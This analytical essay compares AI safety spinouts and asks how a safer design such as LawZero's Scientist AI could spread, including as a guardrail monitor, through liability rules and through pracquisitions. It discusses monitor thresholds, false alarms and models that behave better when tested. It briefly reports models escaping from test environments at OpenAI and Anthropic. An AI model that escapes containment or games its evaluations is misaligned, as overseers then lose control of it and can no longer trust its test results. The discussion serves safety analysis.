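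Investors put $2 billion into the company in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, though it had no product or revenue. It reportedly turned down an offer from Meta to buy it, and Meta then hired away its chief executive, Gross. A company that wants to preempt a spinout but can't buy it can evidently try to hire its people instead.

Safe Superintelligence has not yet disclosed whether it has a new design. In an interview in November 2025, Sutskever divided recent AI history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. He said that more data and computing power would still bring improvements, but that the field was returning to research. His main complaint about current models was that they generalise much worse than people do. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in a few dozen hours without seeing millions of crashes. This complaint is about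 ability, though Sutskever may believe that a model which generalises better would also apply human values more reliably in unfamiliar situations.

In July 2026 Nvidia announced a large investment in Safe Superintelligence and gave it access to its newest chips, enough for about ten times as much computing power as before. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that the company had given Nvidia a rare look at its secret research, which Nvidia considered significant progress. Sutskever said that the company now had research worth scaling up. By then it had raised more than $7 billion but had released no notable model or paper.

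Nvidia's investment in SSI is some evidence that the lab's research is promising, though it is weaker because Nvidia also sells the chips. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the investment at about $5 billion and predicts that Nvidia will get the money back when SSI buys its processors. Nvidia also had no obvious reason to check whether SSI's design was safe.

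In August, Gavin Baker, an investor in the company, said its first model would come out that month. Martin Casado, a partner at another of its backers, wrote that he had been given access to the most important new model of the year, but did not name it. A researcher in Toronto described a model from an unnamed company that seemed to remember everything he had ever written. By early December there was still no public sign of a release.

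According to Globes, Safe Superintelligence's rumoured model changes its own weights while it reads. An ordinary model holds a new document in temporary memory and loses it when the conversation ends. Earlier attempts at continual learning tended to make a model forget old knowledge or lose its safety training, and some experts guess that the company has solved this. But the article says it is far from certain that the company has built a safer AI. If the rumour is true, the model would be as hard to test before release as Google's learned memory.

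A developer could test such a model fairly by giving many copies different reading, including material meant to corrupt them, and then repeating the original safety tests on each copy. If the copies still refused the same dangerous requests after a million pages, that would be real evidence of safety. Safe Superintelligence may have done something like this, but outsiders can't tell. A lab can publish test results without revealing its methods, so commercial secrecy doesn't fully explain why the company has published nothing about safety.

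Its plans may also be changing under pressure. Sutskever originally intended to release nothing before superintelligence. By late 2025 he was saying there might be good reasons to release earlier systems, partly so people could see what AI was becoming. Globes reports that investors have been pressing him to show progress towards a product. Both could explain the change. The founders of SynOptics faced a similar choice when copper wire turned out to sell better than fibre, but safety was not the reason anyone had invested in SynOptics.

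### AMI Labs and Metis Reasoning

AMI Labs, whose executive chairman is Yann LeCun, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to develop JEPA-style world models. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports an April talk in which he repeated his view that language models are a dead end. He also said that almost none of today's agents can predict the effects of their actions, and that it might be dangerous to let a system act without that ability.

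LeCun said that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. That would be soon enough if he is right that language models will stall. If Coxon and Hubinger are right about how quickly language models could become dangerous, AMI Labs may have little to offer in time except for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. The company has given no public evidence that its guardrails work, though its big funding round was less than a year ago.

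Thore Graepel, who helped create AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, left Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026 and introduced the startup Metis Reasoning in October. He told Butcher (2026), in *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*, that the big labs are so focused on scaling that they neglect a lot of other research. This is close to Bengio's complaint.

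Metis separates a system's knowledge from the process that reasons about it. A neural network interprets language and images, and the system explicitly records its beliefs, with the evidence and degree of certainty for each. Suppose a medical assistant built this way has recorded that a patient takes a blood thinner, and that aspirin is risky to combine with it. A doctor could see why the assistant had advised against aspirin, and could delete the first statement if the patient had stopped taking the drug. In a language model, much of the knowledge is spread over billions of weights, where it is harder to find or edit.

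This would make a system's decisions easier to check. But the neural network still has to read the patient's notes, and if it misreads them, the system will reason correctly from a false statement. An explicit record makes such an error easier to find only if someone checks the record, and for a system that adds thousands of statements an hour, the checker would probably have to be another AI.

Graepel calls the design a generalisation of AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. Go suits this approach unusually well because its rules determine exactly what position follows each move and who has won. Medicine and robotics have no such rules, so Metis will need a good model of the world and a way to state what counts as a good outcome, the same two requirements that make guaranteed safe AI difficult.

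Metis has a prototype that, according to Graepel, can reason about scientific problems at PhD level. The scientists who tested it had connections to the founders' biotechnology companies, and Metis has published no independent benchmarks. Graepel expects outsiders to be able to test a sturdier version between January and April 2027, three to six months after the launch. He also claims that reusing verified knowledge will save computing power. If he is right, Metis would have a commercial advantage that most safer designs lack, and even customers who care only about cost and accuracy might adopt its system.

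### Conjecture's cognitive emulation

Conjecture, a London company, tried something with similar aims several years earlier. Its founders included Connor Leahy and Sid Black, who had worked on open language models at EleutherAI. In early 2023 Leahy and his co-founder Gabriel Alfour proposed "cognitive emulation", which meant building AI that reasons as people do, in steps people can follow. Language models could be parts of such a system, but engineers would give each part a small task with known limits, so that they could say in advance what the whole system could and couldn't do.

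For example, an ordinary agent planning a chemistry experiment might produce the plan in one long computation that nobody can fully inspect. A cognitive emulation would use separate steps to look up the known reactions, propose a procedure, check its hazards and estimate its cost. An engineer could build the system without the ability to design new compounds, whereas a developer can only train a language model not to use an ability it still has.

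If each part of Conjecture's proposed system is a language model, it may have abilities its engineers don't know about, so limiting its task doesn't necessarily limit what it can do. If the parts are much simpler, people have to design far more of the system by hand, and such systems have usually performed worse than ones that learn. Conjecture was also trying to build this system with roughly $10 million, when its competitors were spending that much on a single training run.

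Conjecture published essays and, in December 2024, a roadmap for what it now called cognitive software. It doesn't seem to have released a system that outsiders could compare with a language model. Leahy and some of his colleagues increasingly campaigned for governments to restrict the development of superintelligence. The big labs' reasoning models gave customers part of what Conjecture had promised from cognitive emulation, but without the known limits that were supposed to make that approach safe.

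Conjecture's outcome is weak evidence about whether the idea was sound, because nobody fully tested it. The outcome does suggest that a small company can't easily explore a labour-intensive design while also looking for something to sell.

### LawZero

LawZero announced its launch in June 2025, with more than 15 researchers assigned to develop Scientist AI (LawZero, 2025). It started with about $30 million, and its first donors included the Future of Life Institute, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. By August, a grant from the Gates Foundation had brought the total to more than $35 million (LawZero, 2025).

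In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). That is a little over US$200 million, several times the total it had reported raising by the previous summer. If the full amount arrives, it may be just enough for the proof of concept that Bengio wants, but not for a full-scale model.

LawZero said at its launch that it was a nonprofit so that neither the market nor governments could put pressure on it. Two governments are now set to become its largest funders. They have less reason than a venture capitalist to demand a product, but they may want national advantages, jobs or results before an election. Having two helps a little, since neither could end the project by withdrawing alone.

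Of the six organisations, LawZero has published the most detailed argument that its design would be safe. It can publish this because it doesn't need to protect a product, and other researchers can now check the theorem for mistakes. Nobody can check Safe Superintelligence's design this way, although it has raised far more money.

### How many built something safer?

Anthropic kept building scaled language models. AMI Labs, Metis, Conjecture and LawZero all chose a different design, and nobody outside Safe Superintelligence knows what it chose. Conjecture and LawZero made the change mainly for safety, AMI Labs mainly for ability, and Metis for a mixture of accuracy and safety. So Conjecture, the spinout with the least money, was the only one that clearly departed from scaled language models because its founders thought another design would be safer.

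None of the five with a new or secret design has publicly shown that it has a safer system. To do so, it would have to give its system and a language model of similar ability the same tasks, let independent testers try to break both, and compare the serious failures. This would take a lot of testing. If a system completes $n$ independent tasks without a serious failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such tasks is below about

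$$\frac{3}{n}$$

Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 tasks would take about 30,000 tasks in a row without a failure. That is feasible for software but slow for robots. Testing would also miss very rare disasters and systems that behave better during tests, so a design that offers a proof would still be useful.

None of the five spinouts has demonstrated a safer system so far, but that isn't strong evidence that spinouts can't. If each had a 30% chance of doing so by now, the chance that all five would have failed is $0.7^5$, or about 17%. The real chances must have been much lower for the youngest. Metis has been public for less than two months, and Anthropic took about two years to release its first Claude model, even with a method its founders already knew. Conjecture and Safe Superintelligence have had longer, but Conjecture lacked money, and Safe Superintelligence may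 have results that it hasn't shown anyone.

Anthropic has had far more effect on the AI that people use. Its training methods and interpretability tools work on ordinary language models, so other labs could adopt them without rebuilding anything. OpenAI, for example, later trained its reasoning models to consult written safety rules, a method related to Anthropic's. Whether this makes Anthropic a success for safety depends on how much it has also sped up the AI race, and on whether these improvements will be enough to make much more capable models safe.

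Investors have put far more money into the familiar design. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion in November, 8 to 13 times what the other five organisations had raised or been promised in their entire histories. The range depends on whether Safe Superintelligence's $7 billion already includes Nvidia's investment. Alphabet and Nvidia, two of the largest investors, have put money into both Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, so they could profit from a new design while still backing the old one.

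## How could a safer design from outside reach the systems people use?

LawZero can't hope to outspend the labs whose systems it wants to make safer. The C$300 million that Canada and Germany have promised it is worth about US$216 million. In May 2026, in its last funding round before its stock listing, Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion. In millions of dollars, the ratio is

$$\frac{65{,}000}{216} \approx 300$$

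Excluding the roughly $15 billion of that round that large cloud companies had already committed, the ratio is about 230. The gap has since widened. Anthropic (2026) reported in November that it had received $91.6 billion from its listing and $26 billion from a private sale of shares. The listing was larger than first reported because the banks running it bought about $12.2 billion of extra shares under an option. Together, the listing and the private sale raised more than 500 times what the two governments have promised LawZero. Anthropic's revenue was running at over $47 billion a year in May, enough to cover the governments' whole commitment in less than two days.

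These ratios exaggerate the difference in research money, because Anthropic spends a lot on serving customers and LawZero has no customers. They also matter little for small experiments. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada. The ratios matter more for a full-scale model, since Anthropic's agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom in the spring covered up to ten gigawatts of new computing capacity.

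A design that needed less computing power would narrow the gap. An outside lab with 1/300 of an incumbent's money could match it if the lab's design were 300 times as efficient. If the design were 10 times as efficient, the incumbent would still have a 30-fold advantage, which would return to 300-fold if it adopted the design too. Other labs therefore have a strong reason to copy an efficient design, and an outsider can't use efficiency to stay ahead for long unless it keeps its method secret. LawZero publishes its theory, so it is much better placed to influence the incumbents than to beat them.

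### Overtaking the incumbents

An outsider has overtaken a much richer company before. According to *Pathways to AGI*, Google had a working conversational model, LaMDA, by 2021 but did not release it because of concerns about safety and the company's reputation. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used the transformer architecture that Google researchers had published in 2017. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Google rushed to release its own chatbot, Bard, and a factual error in the promotional video reduced the company's market value by $100 billion in a day.

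OpenAI's success is less encouraging for a safer design than it looks. OpenAI already had $1 billion from Microsoft, and received another $10 billion in January 2023. It also got ahead by releasing the kind of system that Google had thought too risky. A lab whose system checks more and refuses more would have to win customers with a more cautious product than its competitors offer.

Elon Musk's xAI caught up with the leading labs in little more than two years. It built a cluster of 100,000 AI chips in 122 days, and could offer its model to the 250 million people who used the social network X every day. So a newcomer can reach the frontier quickly if it has a very rich founder, a ready audience and a method that others have already tested. Someone with a new design would lack at least the tested method. In its haste, xAI also released its Grok-4 model in July 2025 a month before publishing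 a safety report.

A poorer lab could instead wait for computing to get cheaper. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell by two thirds each year, a lab with 1/300 of the incumbents' money could reach their current level in a little over five years. By then the incumbents would probably be far ahead.

A newcomer would have a more realistic chance of overtaking the established labs if language models stopped improving, or if its rival design proved much cheaper. Customers would then switch because of ability or price. The newcomer would become an incumbent with impatient investors of its own, and it might drop whatever made its design safer if customers weren't paying for that.

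### Adding a safety check to existing models

LawZero doesn't need to overtake other labs if they use its predictor as a guardrail. A lab could keep its own model, add the guardrail, and remove the guardrail if it didn't work, so trying it would be fairly easy.

Companies already put controls of this kind around their models. Google has released ShieldGemma, a separate model that moderates content. Microsoft's Copilot can use OpenAI's models, but Microsoft's software limits them to the emails and documents each user already has permission to open. One company can evidently restrict what another company's model does. But *Pathways to AGI* points out that these controls don't cover the models Microsoft sells separately through its cloud service.

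A guardrail around finished products wouldn't cover models inside the labs, which is a more serious gap. It couldn't have stopped the models that escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. To close this gap, a lab would have to use the guardrail during its own tests and internal work. The guardrail would then examine actions that may reveal trade secrets, so the lab would probably insist on running it on its own computers.

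False alarms are another problem, because dangerous actions are presumably rare. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which ten are dangerous. A guardrail that catches nine of these and wrongly blocks one harmless action in a thousand would block about 1,009 actions, only nine of them dangerous. The false alarms would annoy customers, and the lab might be tempted to loosen the guardrail. But a slower, more careful system could review just the blocked actions, which is much easier than reviewing all million. This would work for an agent that edits files overnight, though perhaps not for one that has to respond to a cyberattack within seconds.

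The guardrail also has to predict the effects of what it checks. For a change to a large computer program, this may take almost as much ability as writing the change, so a small Scientist AI might be too weak to check the best agents. LawZero could start from an existing large model, but Bengio has said that this would lose the mathematical guarantee. LawZero has less money than the established labs to train the guardrail at full scale, although a lab that wanted it could pay for the training.

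Someone must also choose the threshold at which the guardrail blocks an action. A lab could set the threshold so high that the guardrail almost never blocked anything, and still advertise the guardrail. Outside testers could check for this by giving the complete system a set of actions known to be dangerous and counting how many it blocked.

Despite these problems, Scientist AI could probably reach AI users most easily as a guardrail, because a lab could adopt it without rebuilding its main product. LawZero was still preparing experiments in late 2026, so the labs have had no finished guardrail to accept or refuse.

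### Copying, hiring and licensing

After Google published the transformer, the design spread quickly because it made models better, and OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all built theirs on it. Anthropic published constitutional AI in 2022 in enough detail for others to reproduce it, but *Pathways to AGI* finds that it hasn't become a shared standard, even though OpenAI later used a related method. Two cases don't prove much, but labs have less reason to copy a method that makes a model safer without making it more useful.

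A company that wants knowledge a smaller rival hasn't published can hire the people who have it. Hutchinson (2026), in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, describes a kind of deal that has become common in AI since 2024, in which a large company hires a start-up's best engineers and pays to license its technology, but doesn't buy the start-up. These deals are much faster than large acquisitions because they avoid the American legal requirement to notify regulators and wait for a review.

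| Start-up | Large company | Date | Money involved | What the start-up did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | Microsoft | March 2024 | About $650 million | Turned to business customers |
| Adept | Amazon | June 2024 | Investors got back their $414 million | Turned to AI agents |
| Character.AI | Google | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Apparently gave up building its own models |
| Enfabrica | Nvidia | September 2025 | Over $900 million | Remained a separate company |

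The technology writer M.G. Siegler described the changes of direction at the first three companies. In July 2025 Google made a similar deal with Windsurf, which makes programming software and had reportedly been discussing a sale to OpenAI. According to Tech Brew (2025), Google hired Windsurf's leaders and licensed some of its technology, and another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of the company. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, warns that such deals often hollow out the company that remains.

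These deals seem to have transferred people much more reliably than designs. Character.AI's co-founder Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer at Google, left Google in 2021 and returned with the 2024 deal. People who worked on AI at Google told the Wall Street Journal they didn't know what the company would do with the technology it licensed. Hutchinson explains that the licence fee mainly compensates investors, who might otherwise sue the founders for leaving with the company's most valuable asset. In the Inflection deal, $620 million was for the licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring.

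A large lab could therefore hire everyone who understood a safer design and let the design lapse, even if it never intended to shelve it. Many of the licences are non-exclusive, so the start-up may still license its technology to others, but the technology is worth much less once the engineers have gone. However, none of the start-ups in the table was known for a safer kind of AI, so we can't tell from the deals how a lab would treat one.

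Founders could prepare for an offer to buy their lab. Hutchinson suggests that investors demand a veto over any deal that amounts to a sale, or the right to start an auction when somebody proposes one. A lab with a safety mission could adapt this by accepting a deal only if the buyer agreed to test its design at a stated size and publish the results. A small lab could also plan from the start to show that its design works and then find a buyer, since the design might do more good in a product with a billion users than in a struggling independent company.

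But a veto can't stop people from resigning one at a time. Three leading researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI executives and researchers began to set up in October 2024, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. *Pathways to AGI* suggests they may have had better offers, or wanted OpenAI's computing power and access to users. LawZero has no shares to sell, which protects it from investors who want a quick return, but it could lose people in the same way.

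### Which alternative projects lasted?

*Pathways to AGI* found that alternative AI projects did best when they fitted a commercial opportunity. It works backwards from a successful product, such as ChatGPT, to trace what made it possible at each step, such as a research paper, an investment or a manager's decision. It links these events in chains of the form "A enables B", weights the more influential ones more heavily, and looks for points where a different choice could have changed the outcome. It also maps how about 60 prominent people moved between some 40 organisations.

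OpenAI's decision to sell access to GPT-3 but keep the model itself private prompted EleutherAI and others to build models that anyone could download. OpenAI also decided to break up its superalignment team.

Starting from today's winners is a much weaker way to find out why other projects failed, because it misses most of the failures, including projects that had a promising market and collapsed anyway. Commercial fit is also easier to recognise after a product has sold. A better test would be to list alternative projects when they began, record which had likely customers, and count the survivors later. If eight out of ten projects with likely customers survived and only two out of ten without them did, that would be real support for the conclusion that commercial fit affects survival.

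The map of people has a similar weakness, because anyone who selects the best-known figures at the leading labs will find that many of them have worked together. *Pathways to AGI* labels many of its explanations as hypotheses, including its suggestion that this small labour market makes the labs' habits become more alike. This is plausible, but the map can't show whether the habits would have differed if fewer people had moved.

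The conclusion about commercial fit may still be right, since it agrees with what happened to the companies that left Xerox. But LawZero can't use it to estimate its own chance of success. The examples behind the conclusion also include few projects that, like LawZero, have large public funding and no product to sell.

### Liability, contracts and public money

Governments can give established labs more reason to adopt a safer design. The draft SAFE AI Act in the United States would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If an agent broke into a company's computers during a test, that company could recover its losses from the developer.

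Let $p_0$ be the yearly chance of an accident with a lab's present design, $p_1$ the chance with a safer one, and $L$ the amount the lab would have to pay afterwards. If the safer design costs an extra $c$ a year, a lab that considers only its own money will adopt it when

$$c < (p_0 - p_1)\,L$$

Suppose a lab's present design has a 2% chance each year of doing $10 billion of damage to outsiders, and a safer one has a 0.5% chance. Switching would prevent an average of $150 million of damage a year, so it would be worthwhile for society as a whole if it cost $100 million a year. A lab that had to compensate victims in full would switch. But if victims can recover only a tenth of their losses, the lab would save just $15 million a year in compensation and keep the old design.

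The calculation works less well for a catastrophe that costs more than the developer owns. Liability might still help a little if the same faults cause both small accidents and catastrophes, because a developer that fixed them to avoid ordinary claims would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

Much would depend on when courts held a developer liable. If a developer could avoid paying by showing that it had followed normal industry practice, using the same design as everyone else would carry the least legal risk. If it had to pay for accidents however careful it had been, it would benefit from any design that prevented them. It might also find cheaper ways to reduce claims, such as giving agents access to fewer systems. Liability would therefore give developers more reason to adopt LawZero's guardrail than a completely new model, which costs more and takes longer to build.

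Insurance could also help a safer design spread. *Pathways to AGI* reports that some insurers are developing products for AI risks while others exclude losses caused by AI. An insurer that trusted a guardrail could charge companies less for using it, as many insurers do for buildings with sprinklers. But insurers set prices using records of past accidents, and a new design has no such record.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

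Governments also buy AI, and could require a guardrail on any agent that works in a hospital or a tax office. This might create a market for safer designs before any law on liability took effect. But governments can also demand fewer restrictions. In February 2026, the Pentagon told Anthropic to give the American military unrestricted use of its models or be labelled a supply-chain risk, which would end its federal contracts. Anthropic refused. A government that makes such demands is unlikely to require a new guardrail.

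Public funding has so far paid for exploration. In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a declaration that named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Seven months later they promised LawZero money, a large amount by the standards of public research on AI safety. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* describes a British-led international alignment programme with a total budget of about C$29 million, less than a tenth of what LawZero was promised.

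The two governments want both to make AI safer and to depend less on foreign technology. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that investing in Scientist AI would help ensure that the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms". These aims could conflict. A design that stayed in Canada and Germany would strengthen their industries but do little to reduce the risk from models built in California or China. If the aim is safety, the governments should want American and Chinese labs to copy the design.

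Bengio says there is a plan to secure billions more for LawZero. Governments could spend some of that money on adoption, for instance by paying the extra running costs for the first hospitals and public agencies that use a guardrail. These early users would provide the accident records that insurers need. A lab could also see whether customers tolerated the false alarms before adding the guardrail to its main product.

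### Does AI-run research make other designs cheaper to try?

If AI agents can do much of the work of AI research, a lab might be able to test unusual designs without taking many people off its main one. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

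Suppose the first test of a new design consists of 100 such tasks. At the March rate, people would have to do 77 of them, and at the October rate only 54. If we ignore the time people spend checking the agents' work, human effort fell by 30% in seven months. A reduction this large should make managers more willing to approve testing a design that is unlikely to work.

But agents may save more work on familiar designs than on new ones. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, compares science to the method that trains neural networks, which repeatedly makes whatever small change reduces the error fastest. If $f_t$ is the current scientific framework and $C$ measures how badly it explains the world, the next one is

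$$f_{t+1} = f_t - \eta\,\nabla C(f_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the speed at which scientists absorb changes. A hiker who always walks downhill in fog will stop in the first hollow, even if there is a much deeper valley beyond the next ridge. According to Mabrok, scientists get stuck in this way because of their habits of thought, their mathematical tools, the institutions that reward them, and wars and politics. For instance, the people who review a new method have usually spent years learning the old one.

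Mabrok considers AI both as a way to explore neglected ideas and as a possible "lock-in amplifier". AI could amplify lock-in in AI research because agents have learned mostly from papers and code about existing designs, so they may be better at improving a transformer than at developing something unfamiliar. Suppose a project on a familiar design and a project on a new one each used to need 100 human tasks. If agents can now do 70 of the tasks for the familiar design and 25 for the new one, people still have to do 30 and 75. Both projects need less human work than before, but the new design now needs two and a half times as much as the familiar one.

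OpenAI's figures suggest that such differences could be large. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Monitoring is probably similar for most neural networks, whereas a new architecture may need a lot of new serving code. Scientist AI could reuse more of the existing code if it kept the transformer. Guaranteed safe AI may benefit most from agents, which already do much of the work of proving that software is correct.

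Mabrok's larger claim, that current science is almost certainly not the best that the same effort could have produced, is harder to assess because nobody can measure how well an undiscovered framework would explain the world. In some of his examples, outsiders eventually succeed. In 1894 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a theory of how wings produce lift, and Cambridge mathematicians dismissed it, partly because he lacked academic credentials. German engineers used similar ideas to make good predictions, and the British later accepted these ideas. Critics might come to accept a safer AI design in the same way, though Lanchester waited decades.

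Agents also don't supply the chips for the experiments they propose. Researchers at OpenAI who worked on other designs reportedly struggled to get computing power. They could face more competition for it if agents propose ten times as many experiments on the main model.

The agents are also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. If LawZero employed 100 researchers who used as much, it would spend $60 million a year on AI, and the money from Canada and Germany would last only about three and a half years even if LawZero spent it on nothing else. A lab that runs its own models pays less than the list price, so AI-run research may widen the gap between incumbents and outsiders.

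An established lab could use AI agents to explore alternative designs if its managers wanted to. Mabrok borrows the computing technique of simulated annealing, in which a program sometimes accepts a worse result so that it can go on to find a better one. A lab with a $5 billion research budget could reserve 5% of it, or $250 million a year, for designs that at first perform worse than its main model. Bengio thinks his proof of concept would cost about that much. Agents could do a growing share of the work, but executives would have to keep funding it while the results still looked worse than those of the model they already sell.
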